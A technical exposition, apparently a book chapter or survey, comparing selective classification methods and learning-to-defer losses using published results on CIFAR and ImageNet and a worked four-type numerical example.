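Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated the two explanations by training networks with all three methods, then ranking the images by each network's softmax response instead of its selection head or abstention output. The table gives error rates in percent on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Training method | Error answering everything | Error at 80% coverage, own output | Error at 80% coverage, softmax response |
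|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 14.32 | – | 4.99 |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77 | 6.00 | 4.47 |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49 | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58 | 5.20 | 4.46 |

For all three methods, softmax response selected inputs better than the output trained to select them. An ordinary classifier with softmax response even outperformed all three methods using their own selection outputs. The methods' losses did produce slightly better classifiers, and Feng and colleagues conclude that this explains the earlier successes.

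The selection head had still learned something useful about where its classifier fails, but less than the classifier's probabilities already contained. If SelectiveNet's error over all images was about 13.77%, its head rejected roughly 65% of the mistakes while rejecting 20% of the images. Softmax response rejected 74% of the mistakes.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate selection head having its own parameters, which can fail to generalise even where the classifier succeeds. They show test images that the head rejected although the classifier was correct and confident, and others that it accepted although the classifier was wrong and unconfident. The one-bit optimum can't explain the gap, because they trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage, and nothing could have beaten an ideal head at its own target coverage.

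Two results limit the conclusion. On CIFAR-10, softmax response didn't improve Deep Gamblers. The errors at 80% coverage were 0.81% with the abstention output and 0.85% with softmax response, and at 70% they were 0.30% and 0.43%, differences of only a handful of images. At 10% coverage on ImageNet100, with either score, SelectiveNet was wrong on 99% of the images it answered, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. Feng and colleagues suspect that a low target lets the network ignore most training examples with little penalty. In that case the target has damaged the classifier itself, and changing the score can't fix it.

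Softmax response has a smaller lead in a much broader comparison. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 24 of them tabular, at coverages from 70% to 99%. Softmax response and a version averaged over several networks had the lowest mean errors. However, depending on the coverage and the kind of task, between 8 and 14 methods formed a leading group with no statistically significant differences. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers each did significantly worse than the leaders at least once, while Self-Adaptive Training never did. It seems that a trained head rarely helps, though it doesn't always hurt.

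On datasets with more than two classes, the benchmark's two worst methods were the losses that Franc and colleagues proved would learn a proper uncertainty score. One is the SELE loss, and the other fits the classifier's loss by squared error, so its minimiser is the conditional risk. Pugnana and colleagues measured error relative to always guessing the most common class. For the squared-error score, this ratio was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so rejecting 30% of the inputs did not reduce it on average. For softmax response, it fell from 0.197 to 0.127. The SELE and squared-error methods trained the classifier on half of the data and kept the other half for the score. This explains a weaker classifier, but not a score that fails to rank inputs. Franc and colleagues had reported much better results for the SELE loss in their own experiments, so its performance seems to depend heavily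 on the setting.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026) calls softmax response the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures. In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Feng and colleagues' test on other data. On CIFAR-100, replacing SelectiveNet's head with softmax response cut the error at 80% coverage from 14.41% to 12.25%. On their version of ImageNet-100, the same change made almost no difference at 80% coverage (11.42% versus 11.25%), but it cut the error at 10% coverage from 4.00% to 0.20%.

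On CIFAR-100, SelectiveNet's error with its own head was 10.4% at 50% coverage and still 9.0% at 10%. When softmax response replaced the head, the error fell from 4.2% to 1.1% over the same range. One would expect the head's error to fall so little if it gave nearly the same value to everything it accepted. Mishra and colleagues offer a compatible explanation based on the training data. A large network can reach almost perfect accuracy on its training examples, so nearly all of their losses are low and the selective loss can't identify the ones that are really difficult.

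Their remedy is an extra term in SelectiveNet's loss, the squared difference between the selection head's output and softmax response. This gives the head a target for every example, even one the classifier has memorised. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, the change cut the head's error from 10.4% to 4.0%. On ImageNet-100 at 80% coverage, the new head's error was 10.61%, slightly lower than the 11.41% for softmax response from the same network, so a trained head can sometimes add information.

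The head may not copy its target closely. Mishra and colleagues also tried raising softmax response to a power before using it as the target. This preserves the order of the inputs, so a head that matched its target exactly would rank them the same way for any power. But the head's error at 80% coverage on CIFAR-100 ranged from 12.0% to 15.9% for powers between 0.5 and 2.5, while the error using softmax response from the same networks stayed between 11.7% and 12.4%.

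A head that copied softmax response perfectly would also copy its mistakes. If the classifier puts 0.95 on the wrong label for type C, the added term pulls g(x) towards 0.95 there, just as it does on type A. The original selective loss pulls g(x) towards 0, but only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on its training examples. Rabanser and Papernot write the selection score as g(x, h), a function of the input and the classifier. Softmax response fits that description because changing the classifier's probabilities immediately changes the score. SelectiveNet's head takes only x as input, so it can get information about the classifier only from the layers they share and from the classifier's errors during training.

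## What does a rejector learn about a classifier that is already fixed?

Once a classifier is trained, one can run it on labelled examples and record whether it was right on each one. Post-hoc training uses this record, along with whether the expert was right on the same example. Keeping the classifier fixed is practical because, as Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, retraining a large language model together with a deferral function could take weeks or months.

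### Two error rates in one score

With a fixed rejection cost, the logistic loss gave the score log(e/c), where e is the classifier's error probability. For deferral, the expert's mistakes replace c:

1[h(x) ≠ y] · log(1 + exp(−r(x))) + 1[m ≠ y] · log(1 + exp(r(x))).

The same derivation gives the minimum at

r = log(classifier's error / expert's error).

An example that the classifier and the expert both get right has no effect on r. One that both get wrong pulls r towards zero, and one that only the classifier gets wrong raises r.

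*Two-stage Learning-to-Defer for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general loss for systems that predict both a category and a number, such as a diagnosis and a length of stay. With one expert, only a category to predict and a logistic surrogate, it reduces to the loss above. The table gives the loss's optimal score for the running example, along with two other scores discussed below.

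| Type | Classifier's error | Expert's error | Log error ratio | Log accuracy ratio | Accuracy gained by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.15 |

At their optimum, the jointly trained losses kept type C. Now that the classifier is fixed, type C has the highest score, because training can no longer correct the classifier's mistakes on it.

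The score, though, measures the classifier's reliability only relative to the expert's. If the classifier errs on 2% of one type of input and the expert on 1%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If they err on 60% and 30%, it is also 0.69. Deferring is right in both cases, but it prevents one error per hundred inputs in the first and thirty in the second. If a new expert errs on only 5% of type D, the score for that type rises from −0.41 to 1.79, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Recovering the classifier's error from r therefore requires knowing the expert's error.

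The optimal rule that Montreuil and colleagues state doesn't quite fit a fixed classifier, because it compares the expert's cost with the lowest cost any model could achieve at x. It would therefore keep type C. Their loss uses the fixed classifier's actual mistakes, so minimizing it defers type C, which is the better decision here.

### Counting correct answers instead of mistakes

Mao and colleagues weight their loss by correct answers. With one expert and the logistic surrogate, it is

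1[h(x) = y] · log(1 + exp(r(x))) + 1[m = y] · log(1 + exp(−r(x))),

which is lowest at the logarithm of the expert's accuracy divided by the classifier's. Now the examples that both get wrong have no effect, and those that both get right pull r towards zero. For types A, B and D the score is the same as with the symmetric softmax loss, since the classifier is already as good as it can be there. For type C it rises from −0.17 to 2.77.

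In one version of the method, r is a learned deferral score minus the classifier's top class score, which stays fixed. The learned score must then equal the top class score plus the log accuracy ratio. It therefore has to reproduce the classifier's confidence so that the subtraction cancels it, and it is meaningful only relative to the top class score.

The two log ratios always give the same decision on whether to defer, but they can rank inputs differently. Suppose again that the expert must take three quarters of the inputs. Ranking by the error ratio defers C, B and D, for an average loss of 0.225, while ranking by the accuracy ratio defers C, B and A, for an average loss of 0.20. But the accuracy ratio can also rank inputs badly. Suppose that, in a problem with many classes, the classifier is right 5% of the time on one input and the expert 15%, while on another input the classifier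 is right 60% of the time and the expert 90%. The accuracy ratio ranks the first input higher for deferral, although deferring it raises accuracy by only 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second.

With several experts, Montreuil and colleagues weight each option by the total cost of all the other options. On type D, the classifier and the first expert have errors of 0.30 and 0.45. If a second expert with an error of 0.25 joins, the weights become 0.70 for the classifier, 0.55 for the first expert and 0.75 for the second. The second expert correctly gets the largest weight, but the first expert's score relative to the classifier moves from −0.41 to −0.24, although neither one's error has changed. With Mao and colleagues' weights, this relative score is −0.24 however many experts there are.

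Mao and colleagues tested their loss with a small fixed network that classified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Deferring to one, two or three larger networks raised the system's accuracy to 72.6%, 75.8% and 77.7%. These figures don't show how well the rejector chooses which images to defer, because sending every image to a better network would also raise accuracy. With a penalty of between 0.30 and 0.34 for each deferral, three larger networks raised accuracy to only 72.4%. If the rejector was near its optimum, most of the earlier gain came from images on which the expected benefit of deferring was smaller than that penalty.

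### Learning the classifier's risk by itself

The simplest way to get absolute reliability is to leave the expert out and fit a score to the classifier's recorded loss by squared error, a regression method that Franc and colleagues analysed alongside SELE. Unlike SELE, which recovers the conditional risk only up to a common factor, regression recovers its actual value, so one can compare the score with any rejection cost or with a second score fitted to an expert's mistakes.

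*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière et al., 2019) introduces ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the fixed classifier gives to the true label. On a training example, this probability is more informative than a record of right or wrong, since it distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. If it is above one half, the classifier must have been right.

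With squared error, ConfidNet's optimal output is the chance that a label drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities is correct. This is the same sum that governs the linear deferral loss when the class scores are fixed. If the classifier puts 0.95 on the wrong label for type C, ConfidNet's optimal output is 0.095. ConfidNet should therefore flag type C for rejection, whereas softmax response would give it a confidence of 0.95.

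ConfidNet's output still mixes how often the classifier is right with how confident it is. The classifier errs on 5% of type A and 30% of type D. Suppose it gave the likelier label a probability of only 0.55 on A but 0.99 on D. ConfidNet's optimal outputs would then be about 0.55 for A and 0.70 for D, making A look riskier than D despite its lower error rate.

Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, study a task in which a language model rewrites a sentence from Wikipedia so that it makes sense outside its passage. A sentence may have many acceptable rewrites, so a person has to judge whether a new one is correct rather than check it against a list of reference answers. They labelled 2,000 of the model's outputs by hand and judged 89% of them acceptable.

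With the sign changed so that a positive r means reject, their loss is

exp((a/2) · (v − r)) + c · exp(b · r),

where v is 1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, and a and b are positive constants. Once a is chosen, only one value of b puts the zero point at an error probability of c. The optimal score then rises steadily with the classifier's error, so one can recover the error from it. With a = 4, the value used for the rewriting task, and c = 0.2, the scores are −0.065 for A, 0.021 for D, 0.036 for B and 0.083 for C. These gaps are narrow, so a small error in a trained score would mean a large error in the recovered probability.

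At an error rate of 5.1%, rejectors trained with this loss accepted 88.1% of the outputs, while a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy to predict whether the output was acceptable accepted 64.4%. Thresholding the language model's own probability accepted only 46.7%, with a higher error rate of 6.2%. No method could have accepted more than about 94% at an error rate of 5%.

Cross-entropy also elicits the probability that an output is right, so with unlimited data both rejectors would rank the outputs identically. The gap between them must come from differences in training on about 1,500 examples, possibly because Mohri and colleagues trained a separate rejector for each value of c, which let them fit each one to a particular error rate.

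Unlike SelectiveNet's head, their rejector receives the model's output as well as the input, so two rewrites of the same sentence can get different scores. In further tests on images, Mohri and colleagues found it important to give the rejector the classifier's top probability as an extra input. Evidently, a rejector trained on the classifier's mistakes still benefits from the classifier's own confidence.

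### When is the classifier's confidence enough?

On ordinary data, cascades that defer on low confidence work well without a trained rejector. In experiments by Soen and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the smaller network was right on about 65.2% of the images and the larger one on about 69.4%. Using the larger network only for the half of the images on which the smaller one was least confident gave 70.2% accuracy, which was better than using the larger network for all of them.

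Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence-based deferral should fail. In the first, the smaller network was trained on all of ImageNet, while the larger one was trained on every dog image and a varying fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 100%, learned deferral rules did little better than confidence thresholding. When it was 4% or 2%, they did clearly better, especially when the system could defer few images. The learned rules sent mainly dogs to the larger network, while confidence thresholding also sent other images on which the smaller network had low confidence.

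In the second experiment, the training images of 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's classes had random labels. The learned rules beat confidence over a wide range of deferral rates because they made fewer useless calls to the larger network on those classes. In the third, some classes had 500 training images and others had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes, and the best learned rule identified and deferred images from them.

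Jitkrittum and colleagues report these results as curves of accuracy against the share of images deferred. They compared three learned rules, each estimating a different quantity:

| Rule | What it learns to predict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller is, otherwise 0 | Squared error |
| Diff-Prob | The larger model's probability for the true label minus the smaller's | Absolute error |
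| MaxProb | The larger model's highest class probability | Squared error |

Diff-01's optimal output is the accuracy gained by deferring, shown in the last column of this section's first table. Diff-01 is the only one of the three whose optimal output is always the quantity that the optimal rule requires. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the excess loss from an imperfect estimate is at most twice the estimate's root-mean-square error, so an error of 0.05 adds at most 0.10 to the loss.

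Diff-Prob is trained with absolute error, so its optimum is a median rather than an average. With two classes, this median is the larger model's advantage on the likelier label, whether that label has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. How the two models compare when the other label is true does not affect the optimum.

MaxProb subtracts the smaller model's confidence from the larger model's predicted confidence, so its training never uses the smaller model's mistakes. If the larger model's confidence on type C were 0.80 and the smaller model put 0.95 on the wrong label, the difference would be −0.15 and the system would answer instead of deferring. A post-hoc rule can therefore still fail to defer on type C.

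All three rules receive only the smaller model's class probabilities as input. If the classifier produces the same probabilities on A and C, no such rule can separate them. Diff-01's best output is then 0.35 for both, the average of −0.05 and 0.75, and the system defers A along with C. In this example the deferral loss rises only slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.20, but the score no longer matches the value for either type.

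Learned rules can also fail. If the larger model's confidence is hard to predict from the smaller model's output, MaxProb learns roughly a constant, and the system falls back to thresholding confidence. In the dog experiment with 8% of the other images, Diff-01 fitted its training data well but failed to generalise, despite being a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

### Comparing the inputs on which each model does best

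Soen and colleagues start from distributions of inputs instead of error rates. They define a model's "ideal distribution" as the best compromise between making the inputs it gets wrong less common and staying close to the true frequencies. If the penalty for moving away from the true frequencies is γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each input type's frequency is multiplied by exp(−error/γ), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The constant γ is called the temperature, and a lower value allows bigger changes.

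At γ = 0.5, the classifier's ideal distribution in the example is 44% A, 22% B, 7% C and 27% D. The expert's is 32% A, 26% B, 26% C and 16% D. The system defers an input if the classifier's share divided by the expert's falls below a threshold. The ratios are 1.38 for A, 0.84 for B, 0.28 for C and 1.69 for D. If there is no penalty for consulting the expert, the threshold is 1.25, the ratio for an input on which both are equally accurate, so the system defers B and C.

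This description in terms of regions of inputs is equivalent to the earlier ones in terms of reliability. An input's true frequency appears in both ideal distributions and cancels in their ratio, leaving a constant times exp((expert's error − classifier's error)/γ). Thresholding this ratio is the same as thresholding the accuracy gained by deferring, so it recovers Chow's rule for a fixed classifier and an expert. An input x therefore belongs to the classifier's region when the classifier does well enough there compared with the expert.

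If type A comes to make up half of all inputs, both ideal distributions change and the threshold moves from 1.25 to 1.09, but the decisions stay the same. Soen and colleagues' training loss leaves out the rescaling, so the score it elicits doesn't change either. They point out a similar loss in anomaly detection, which compares the data distribution with a fixed reference. In that loss, an input's frequency doesn't cancel, so the score depends on how common the input is.

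The ideal distributions over inputs are hard to use in training because each weight depends on the model's error probability at x, and a dataset usually has only one label for each x. Soen and colleagues therefore reweight pairs of inputs and labels. With 0-1 loss, a correct answer gets weight 1 and a wrong one gets exp(−1/γ), which is 0.135 at γ = 0.5. Every example enters the loss twice, once with the classifier's weight and once with the expert's, and the rejector learns to distinguish the two weighted datasets.

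This second version is related to Chow's rule with label probabilities altered to give more weight to labels that the expert gets right. The connection is looser than in the first version. Soen and colleagues prove only that, with a suitable threshold, the expert-weighted Chow's rule would also defer every input that the second version defers.

With 0-1 loss, the optimal score under Soen and colleagues' loss depends only on the accuracies of the classifier and the expert. As the temperature approaches zero, wrong answers lose all their weight and the logistic form becomes Mao and colleagues' two-stage loss with the sign reversed, so two different starting points lead to the same log accuracy ratio. At high temperatures, the ranking approaches a ranking by the accuracy gained from deferring, as with Diff-01. When deferring carries an extra penalty, the classifier and the expert need different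 temperatures for the decisions to be right. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 and the expert's temperature is 0.5, the classifier's must be about 0.63.

Soen and colleagues compared their density-ratio loss with confidence thresholding, the two-stage loss, Diff-01 and a version of MaxProb. They used CIFAR-100 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions), with the same three kinds of disturbance that Jitkrittum and colleagues studied. The methods performed similarly on undisturbed data. On disturbed data, the density-ratio loss generally came first or second. Confidence thresholding and the two-stage loss did extremely badly on DermaMNIST with a specialist expert. Diff-01 beat the density-ratio loss in that setting and on CIFAR-100 with rare classes, but failed on PathMNIST with a specialist.

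Soen and colleagues trained the learned rules on separate, undisturbed data, which gave the rules an advantage over confidence thresholding in these tests. When labels are noisy or some classes are rare, part of the rules' lead may come from that extra data rather than from a better target.

The choice of surrogate also mattered more than the theory suggests. At low temperature, the optimal scores for the squared loss, the logistic loss and two others all rank inputs by the accuracy ratio. In practice, squared loss did best, while logistic loss did consistently worse than the rest and its results varied greatly between training runs. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 should have brought the ranking closer to a ranking by accuracy gained, but it lowered performance in some settings.

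## What changes when models are limited and data are finite?

A real network has a limited number of parameters and training examples, so it seldom reaches the optimal scores above. It may be unable to fit every region of the data at once, and the best inputs to defer then depend on which regions the classifier fits poorly.

### One line for two groups

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of inputs, two labels, and a classifier and a rejector that can each draw only one straight line. The expert is always right on the larger group. A line cannot separate the labels there, because the boundary is curved in one part of the group and only the expert's extra information distinguishes the labels in another. In the smaller group, a line separates the labels well. A classifier that learns alone minimises its average error over all inputs, and its line will probably suit neither group.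 The better system uses the rejector's line to separate the groups and the classifier's line only for the smaller group.

The four-type example can show the same effect in numbers. Suppose the more likely label is "ill" for type A and "healthy" for type C. Suppose also that the classifier comes from a family too limited to distinguish the two types, so it must give both the same label, while the rejector can still distinguish them.

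| Classifier's label for A and C | Its error on A | Its error on C | Best types to defer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.05 | 0.95 | B and C | 0.1875 |
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.05 | A and B | 0.1625 |

If type A is even slightly more common, a classifier that learns alone picks "ill". This is the fixed classifier from the earlier sections. A system that takes the expert into account should pick "healthy", because the expert is more accurate on A than on C. The accuracy gained by deferring type A then rises from −0.05 to 0.85, even though the data and the expert haven't changed.

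The rejector is right to defer on type A, since this classifier errs on 95% of it. But the classifier errs there only because the expert was available during training to handle those inputs. The boundary between answering and deferring therefore reflects how training divided the inputs between the classifier and the expert, and does not show that type A is difficult.

The standard softmax loss doesn't find this division. Let s_k be class k's share of the total class probability, which is p_k / (1 − p_defer). Mozannar and Sontag's loss can then be written as

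−log s_y − log(1 − p_defer) − 1[m = y] · log p_defer.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy and doesn't involve the expert, so if the model can set p_defer freely, it learns the same class scores as it would without an expert. With A and C equally common, each label gets a share of one half on these types. The system defers A, B and C, and its average loss is 0.20, higher than in either row of the table.

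A simulation by Mozannar and Sontag fits this account. They used linear models on 200 random problems, each with two groups. With w = 0, where w is again the weight on the class term when the expert is right, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the confidence method, and it matched a system that was given each training example's group. With w = 0.5 or 1, it did no better than the confidence method. At w = 0 the classifier learns only from examples the expert gets wrong, so its linear boundary can fit the other group.

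With unrestricted functions, though, w = 0 is a bad choice. The defer output then equals α, while the output for class k is the probability that the label is k and the expert is wrong. If the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on the label, the system defers all four types in the example, which gives a loss of 0.2375 instead of 0.15.

### Joint and staged learning

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much worse two-stage training ("staged learning" in the paper) can be than finding the best classifier and rejector together. The bounds use the VC dimension of each model family, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Call it d_h for the classifier's family and d_r for the rejector's. With two classes, whatever the families, some combination of data and expert makes the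 gap in error at least 1/(d_h + 1). For well-chosen families, the gap never exceeds d_r/d_h.

A linear classifier with ten features, as in the simulation above, has a VC dimension of 11, so its worst-case gap is at least 8 percentage points. If d_h is 1,000 and d_r is 10, the worst case for well-chosen families lies between 0.1 and 1 point. The upper bound is uninformative when the two families are equally large. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, with an expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest, the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew, as the theory suggests. A large classifier may still need to defer to the expert, but taking the expert into account during its training helps less.

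Charusaie and colleagues found staged learning more accurate than joint training when the expert had answered only a small share of the examples. In staged learning, the classifier can learn from every labelled example, including those the expert never saw, and only the rejector needs the expert's answers. Starting joint training from a classifier that had already seen all the labels helped, but joint training was still less accurate.

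When every example has an expert answer, joint training can do better on a small dataset instead. Mozannar and Sontag trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 70.1% system accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the confidence method, which has to train two networks on the same few images. In an experiment with CIFAR-10H, a set of crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10 images, they filled in missing answers by modelling the annotators' errors on about 5,000 images and using that model's predictions for the other 50,000. Most of the rejector's information about the expert therefore came from these predictions. System accuracy was 96.3%, against 95.1% for the confidence method.

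Limits on models and data can change the best rejector even when the ideal rule is known. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the expert was perfect on the first k classes of CIFAR-10 and guessed on the others, so the ideal rule is to defer images from the first k classes. They trained a rejector to recognise those images, but their joint system beat it by 1.9 points on average. They attribute this to the rejector ignoring the classifier's confidence. A network that sometimes misjudges which classes an image might belong to does better if it also considers that confidence.

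### Realizable consistency

Ordinary consistency does not cover these cases because it assumes unrestricted functions. Realizable consistency applies to a limited family, but only for problems that some classifier and rejector in the family solve without errors. A surrogate is realizable consistent if minimising it within the family always gives an error-free system on such problems.

The softmax and one-vs-all losses don't have it. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on inputs with 30 features, using one random half-space as the ideal classifier and another as the ideal rejector. On the side to keep, the labels followed the ideal classifier and the human erred 30% of the time. On the side to defer, the labels were random but the human was always right. A linear pair with zero error therefore existed, yet every earlier method they tried missed it, even with more training data. Their exact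 mixed-integer program came close to zero error, and so did a new loss,

−2 · log(p_y + 1[m = y] · p_defer).

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the human is wrong. When the human is right, only the sum of the label and deferral outputs matters, so the loss does not penalise deferring an example instead of fitting its label. The softmax loss does penalise this, and it pushes the classifier to fit random labels on the deferred side of the test.

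The new loss still helped when no perfect pair existed, though by less. In a noisy version of the test, the best possible error was about 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method, the softmax loss, 21.4%.

Since the classifier is allowed to be wrong wherever the human is right, it may have high error over a large part of the data. Mozannar and colleagues therefore offer a version of the loss that includes some ordinary cross-entropy. This lets the classifier learn from deferred examples but loses the guarantee, so they choose the deferral threshold afterwards on validation data.

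They couldn't establish whether their new loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Neither property implies the other. The softmax loss has only ordinary consistency, and a mixture loss based on Madras et al. (2018) has only realizable consistency. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that the new loss has both.

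Their proof relies on the expert's answer being a function of x. Suppose instead that the expert on type D were right 74% of the time whichever label is true, which would require information beyond x. The loss is then lowest with outputs of 0.45 for the likelier label, 0.13 for the other label and 0.42 for deferring. The system answers instead of deferring, although its classifier is right only 70% of the time. With one expert, the loss is twice the mixture loss that Verma and co-authors proved inconsistent, but it is paired with a different rule for deciding who answers.

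Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove both properties for a loss that allows any cost of deferring that depends on x and y, which covers experts with extra information. When the cost is the expert's error, this is the linear loss from the earlier sections. The loss with the broadest guarantees here therefore has an optimal output that contains no probability. It is also hard to minimise. On types A and C with the limited classifier, its global minimum is at the better division, which sends A to the expert. But it also has a local minimum at the other division, where gradient descent can get stuck if it starts near a classifier trained alone.

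On real data these guarantees have made little visible difference. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on hate speech, criminal recidivism and CIFAR-10H. The best and worst system accuracies were less than one percentage point apart on each dataset, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The choice of loss had a much larger effect on coverage, the share of cases the model decided rather than deferred, which ranged from 48% to 70% on the recidivism data.

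Mao and colleagues (2025) prove that, when the classifier is already fixed and there is one expert, the loss that counts mistakes has realizable consistency, but their earlier loss, which counts correct answers, does not. Examples that both the classifier and the expert get right show why. They add nothing to the loss that counts mistakes, so a rejector that perfectly separates the remaining examples can bring that loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its scores. In the loss that counts correct answers, each of these examples adds log(1 + exp(r)) + log(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the rejector's score. This sum is at least 2 log 2, about 1.39, and grows as r moves away from zero. A linear rejector may therefore shift its boundary to keep scores small on examples where the choice doesn't matter.

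When there are more than two options, the proof for the newer loss requires that at most one of them is right on each example. In experiments with three experts on four image datasets, the newer loss improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

### How a consultation fee blurs the labels

Training can also fall short when the model is large enough. In 2022 Narasimhan and co-authors found that classifiers underfit, meaning that they fail to learn even their training data well, when consulting the expert carries a fixed fee f. In their version of the softmax loss, the fee adds f to the weight of every class on every example. The optimal output for class k becomes

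p_k = (η_k + f) / (1 + K · f + α),

where K is the number of classes.

Suppose there are 100 classes, the label is certain, the expert is right 80% of the time and the fee f is 0.1. The fee lowers the optimal output for the true class from 0.56 to 0.09 and raises the output for each wrong class from 0 to 0.008. With ten classes, these outputs would be 0.39 and 0.04. The true class still has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent, but a small training error can now change the order of the outputs.

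The supplementary material for *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* shows that on CIFAR-100, the true label's lead over the others shrinks as the fee rises. The effect is milder on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. It also appears with the one-vs-all loss, where it sets in sharply once the fee exceeds zero. It is absent when the fee is zero or when deferring has a constant cost in place of the expert's errors, as in learning to reject.

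The remedy is to leave the fee out of training and apply it afterwards. Without a fee, the softmax outputs determine α and η, and the system should defer when α − f exceeds the largest η_k. In terms of the outputs, that means deferring when

(1 + f) · p_defer − f > max_k p_k.

For type B, the outputs are 0.444 for deferring and 0.333 for the likelier label. At a fee of 0.1, the left side is 0.39, so the system defers. At a fee of 0.25, it is 0.31, so the system answers. Both decisions are correct. The method relies on a loss that trains the system to estimate probabilities, because a fee can't be subtracted from a yes-or-no output.

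A second version of the remedy trains a separate rejector for the fixed classifier. The rejector's score is the difference between the two estimated accuracies plus a learned correction that depends on x. Narasimhan and colleagues say the correction makes up for errors in the first model's estimates.

A 2024 paper that shares several authors with *When More Experts Hurt* uses a loss that removes the problem during training instead. Liu and colleagues describe this loss as using the network's own intermediate predictions to eliminate the extra weight on the wrong labels.

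### Several experts and the gradient

With several experts, underfitting appears even without a fee. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet together with a growing number of simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new expert added useful knowledge, so the best possible system could only improve, but the trained classifier got worse, and eventually so did the whole system.

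The optimal outputs are part of the cause, since they shrink as the experts' accuracies add up. Montreuil and colleagues point to another cause in the individual training steps. If n experts are right on an example, the slope of the softmax loss with respect to the score of option i is

(1 + n) · p_i − 1[i is the true class or a correct expert].

In ordinary classification, the gradient multiplies p_i by 1. If six of eight experts are right, it multiplies p_i by 7, so training pushes the wrong classes' scores down seven times as hard. The gradient for the true class's score is then 7p_y − 1, so gradient descent raises that score only while p_y is below 1/7 and lowers it after that, whereas ordinary training always raises it. Examples that most experts get right are usually easy, so training puts the most weight where the choice between classifier and expert matters least.

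Liu and colleagues considered a loss that counts only the highest-scoring expert on each example. This loss jumps whenever a correct expert and an incorrect one swap places at the top, so it is unsuitable for gradient descent. Their winner-take-all loss chooses only among the correct experts, which removes the jump and keeps the factor at 2 or below.

Montreuil and colleagues show that the slope for a correct expert who doesn't have the highest score is 2p_i, with nothing subtracted, so training lowers that expert's score just as it would if the expert were wrong. Suppose two experts are both right, with outputs of 0.30 and 0.29. The slopes are −0.40 and +0.58, so the next step raises the first expert's score and lowers the second's. A small lead at the start of training, which may be due to chance, can become permanent.

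The paper tested this with a rare specialist. On inputs that the specialist and another expert both labelled correctly, the rejector trained with the winner-take-all loss never selected the specialist, while the one trained with the paper's own decoupled loss did so 99.4% of the time.

Other losses have different weaknesses. With the linear loss, the total gradient pushing up the scores of the acceptable options is S(1 − S), where S is their combined probability. If a network starts with S = 0.01 on an example, this gradient is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the loss −log S, so the network learns little from the examples it gets most wrong. With the asymmetric softmax, each expert's estimated accuracy depends on the class scores as well as that expert's own score. Errors in these estimates therefore affect the classifier's training, and this interference grows with the number of experts.

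### How the decoupled loss fared

Because the decoupled loss keeps its outputs separate, an expert's score does not affect the loss gradient for another expert's score or for the classifier's. Montreuil and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
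|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Winner-take-all | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Linear | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

Only the decoupled loss did better than having no experts, by about one point. The linear loss left the classifier no better than chance on the ten classes, and the constant 70.3% suggests that the system deferred everything. But Mao and colleagues got good results from the same loss with two experts who knew different classes. With the winner-take-all loss, deferring made the system less accurate than its classifier alone.

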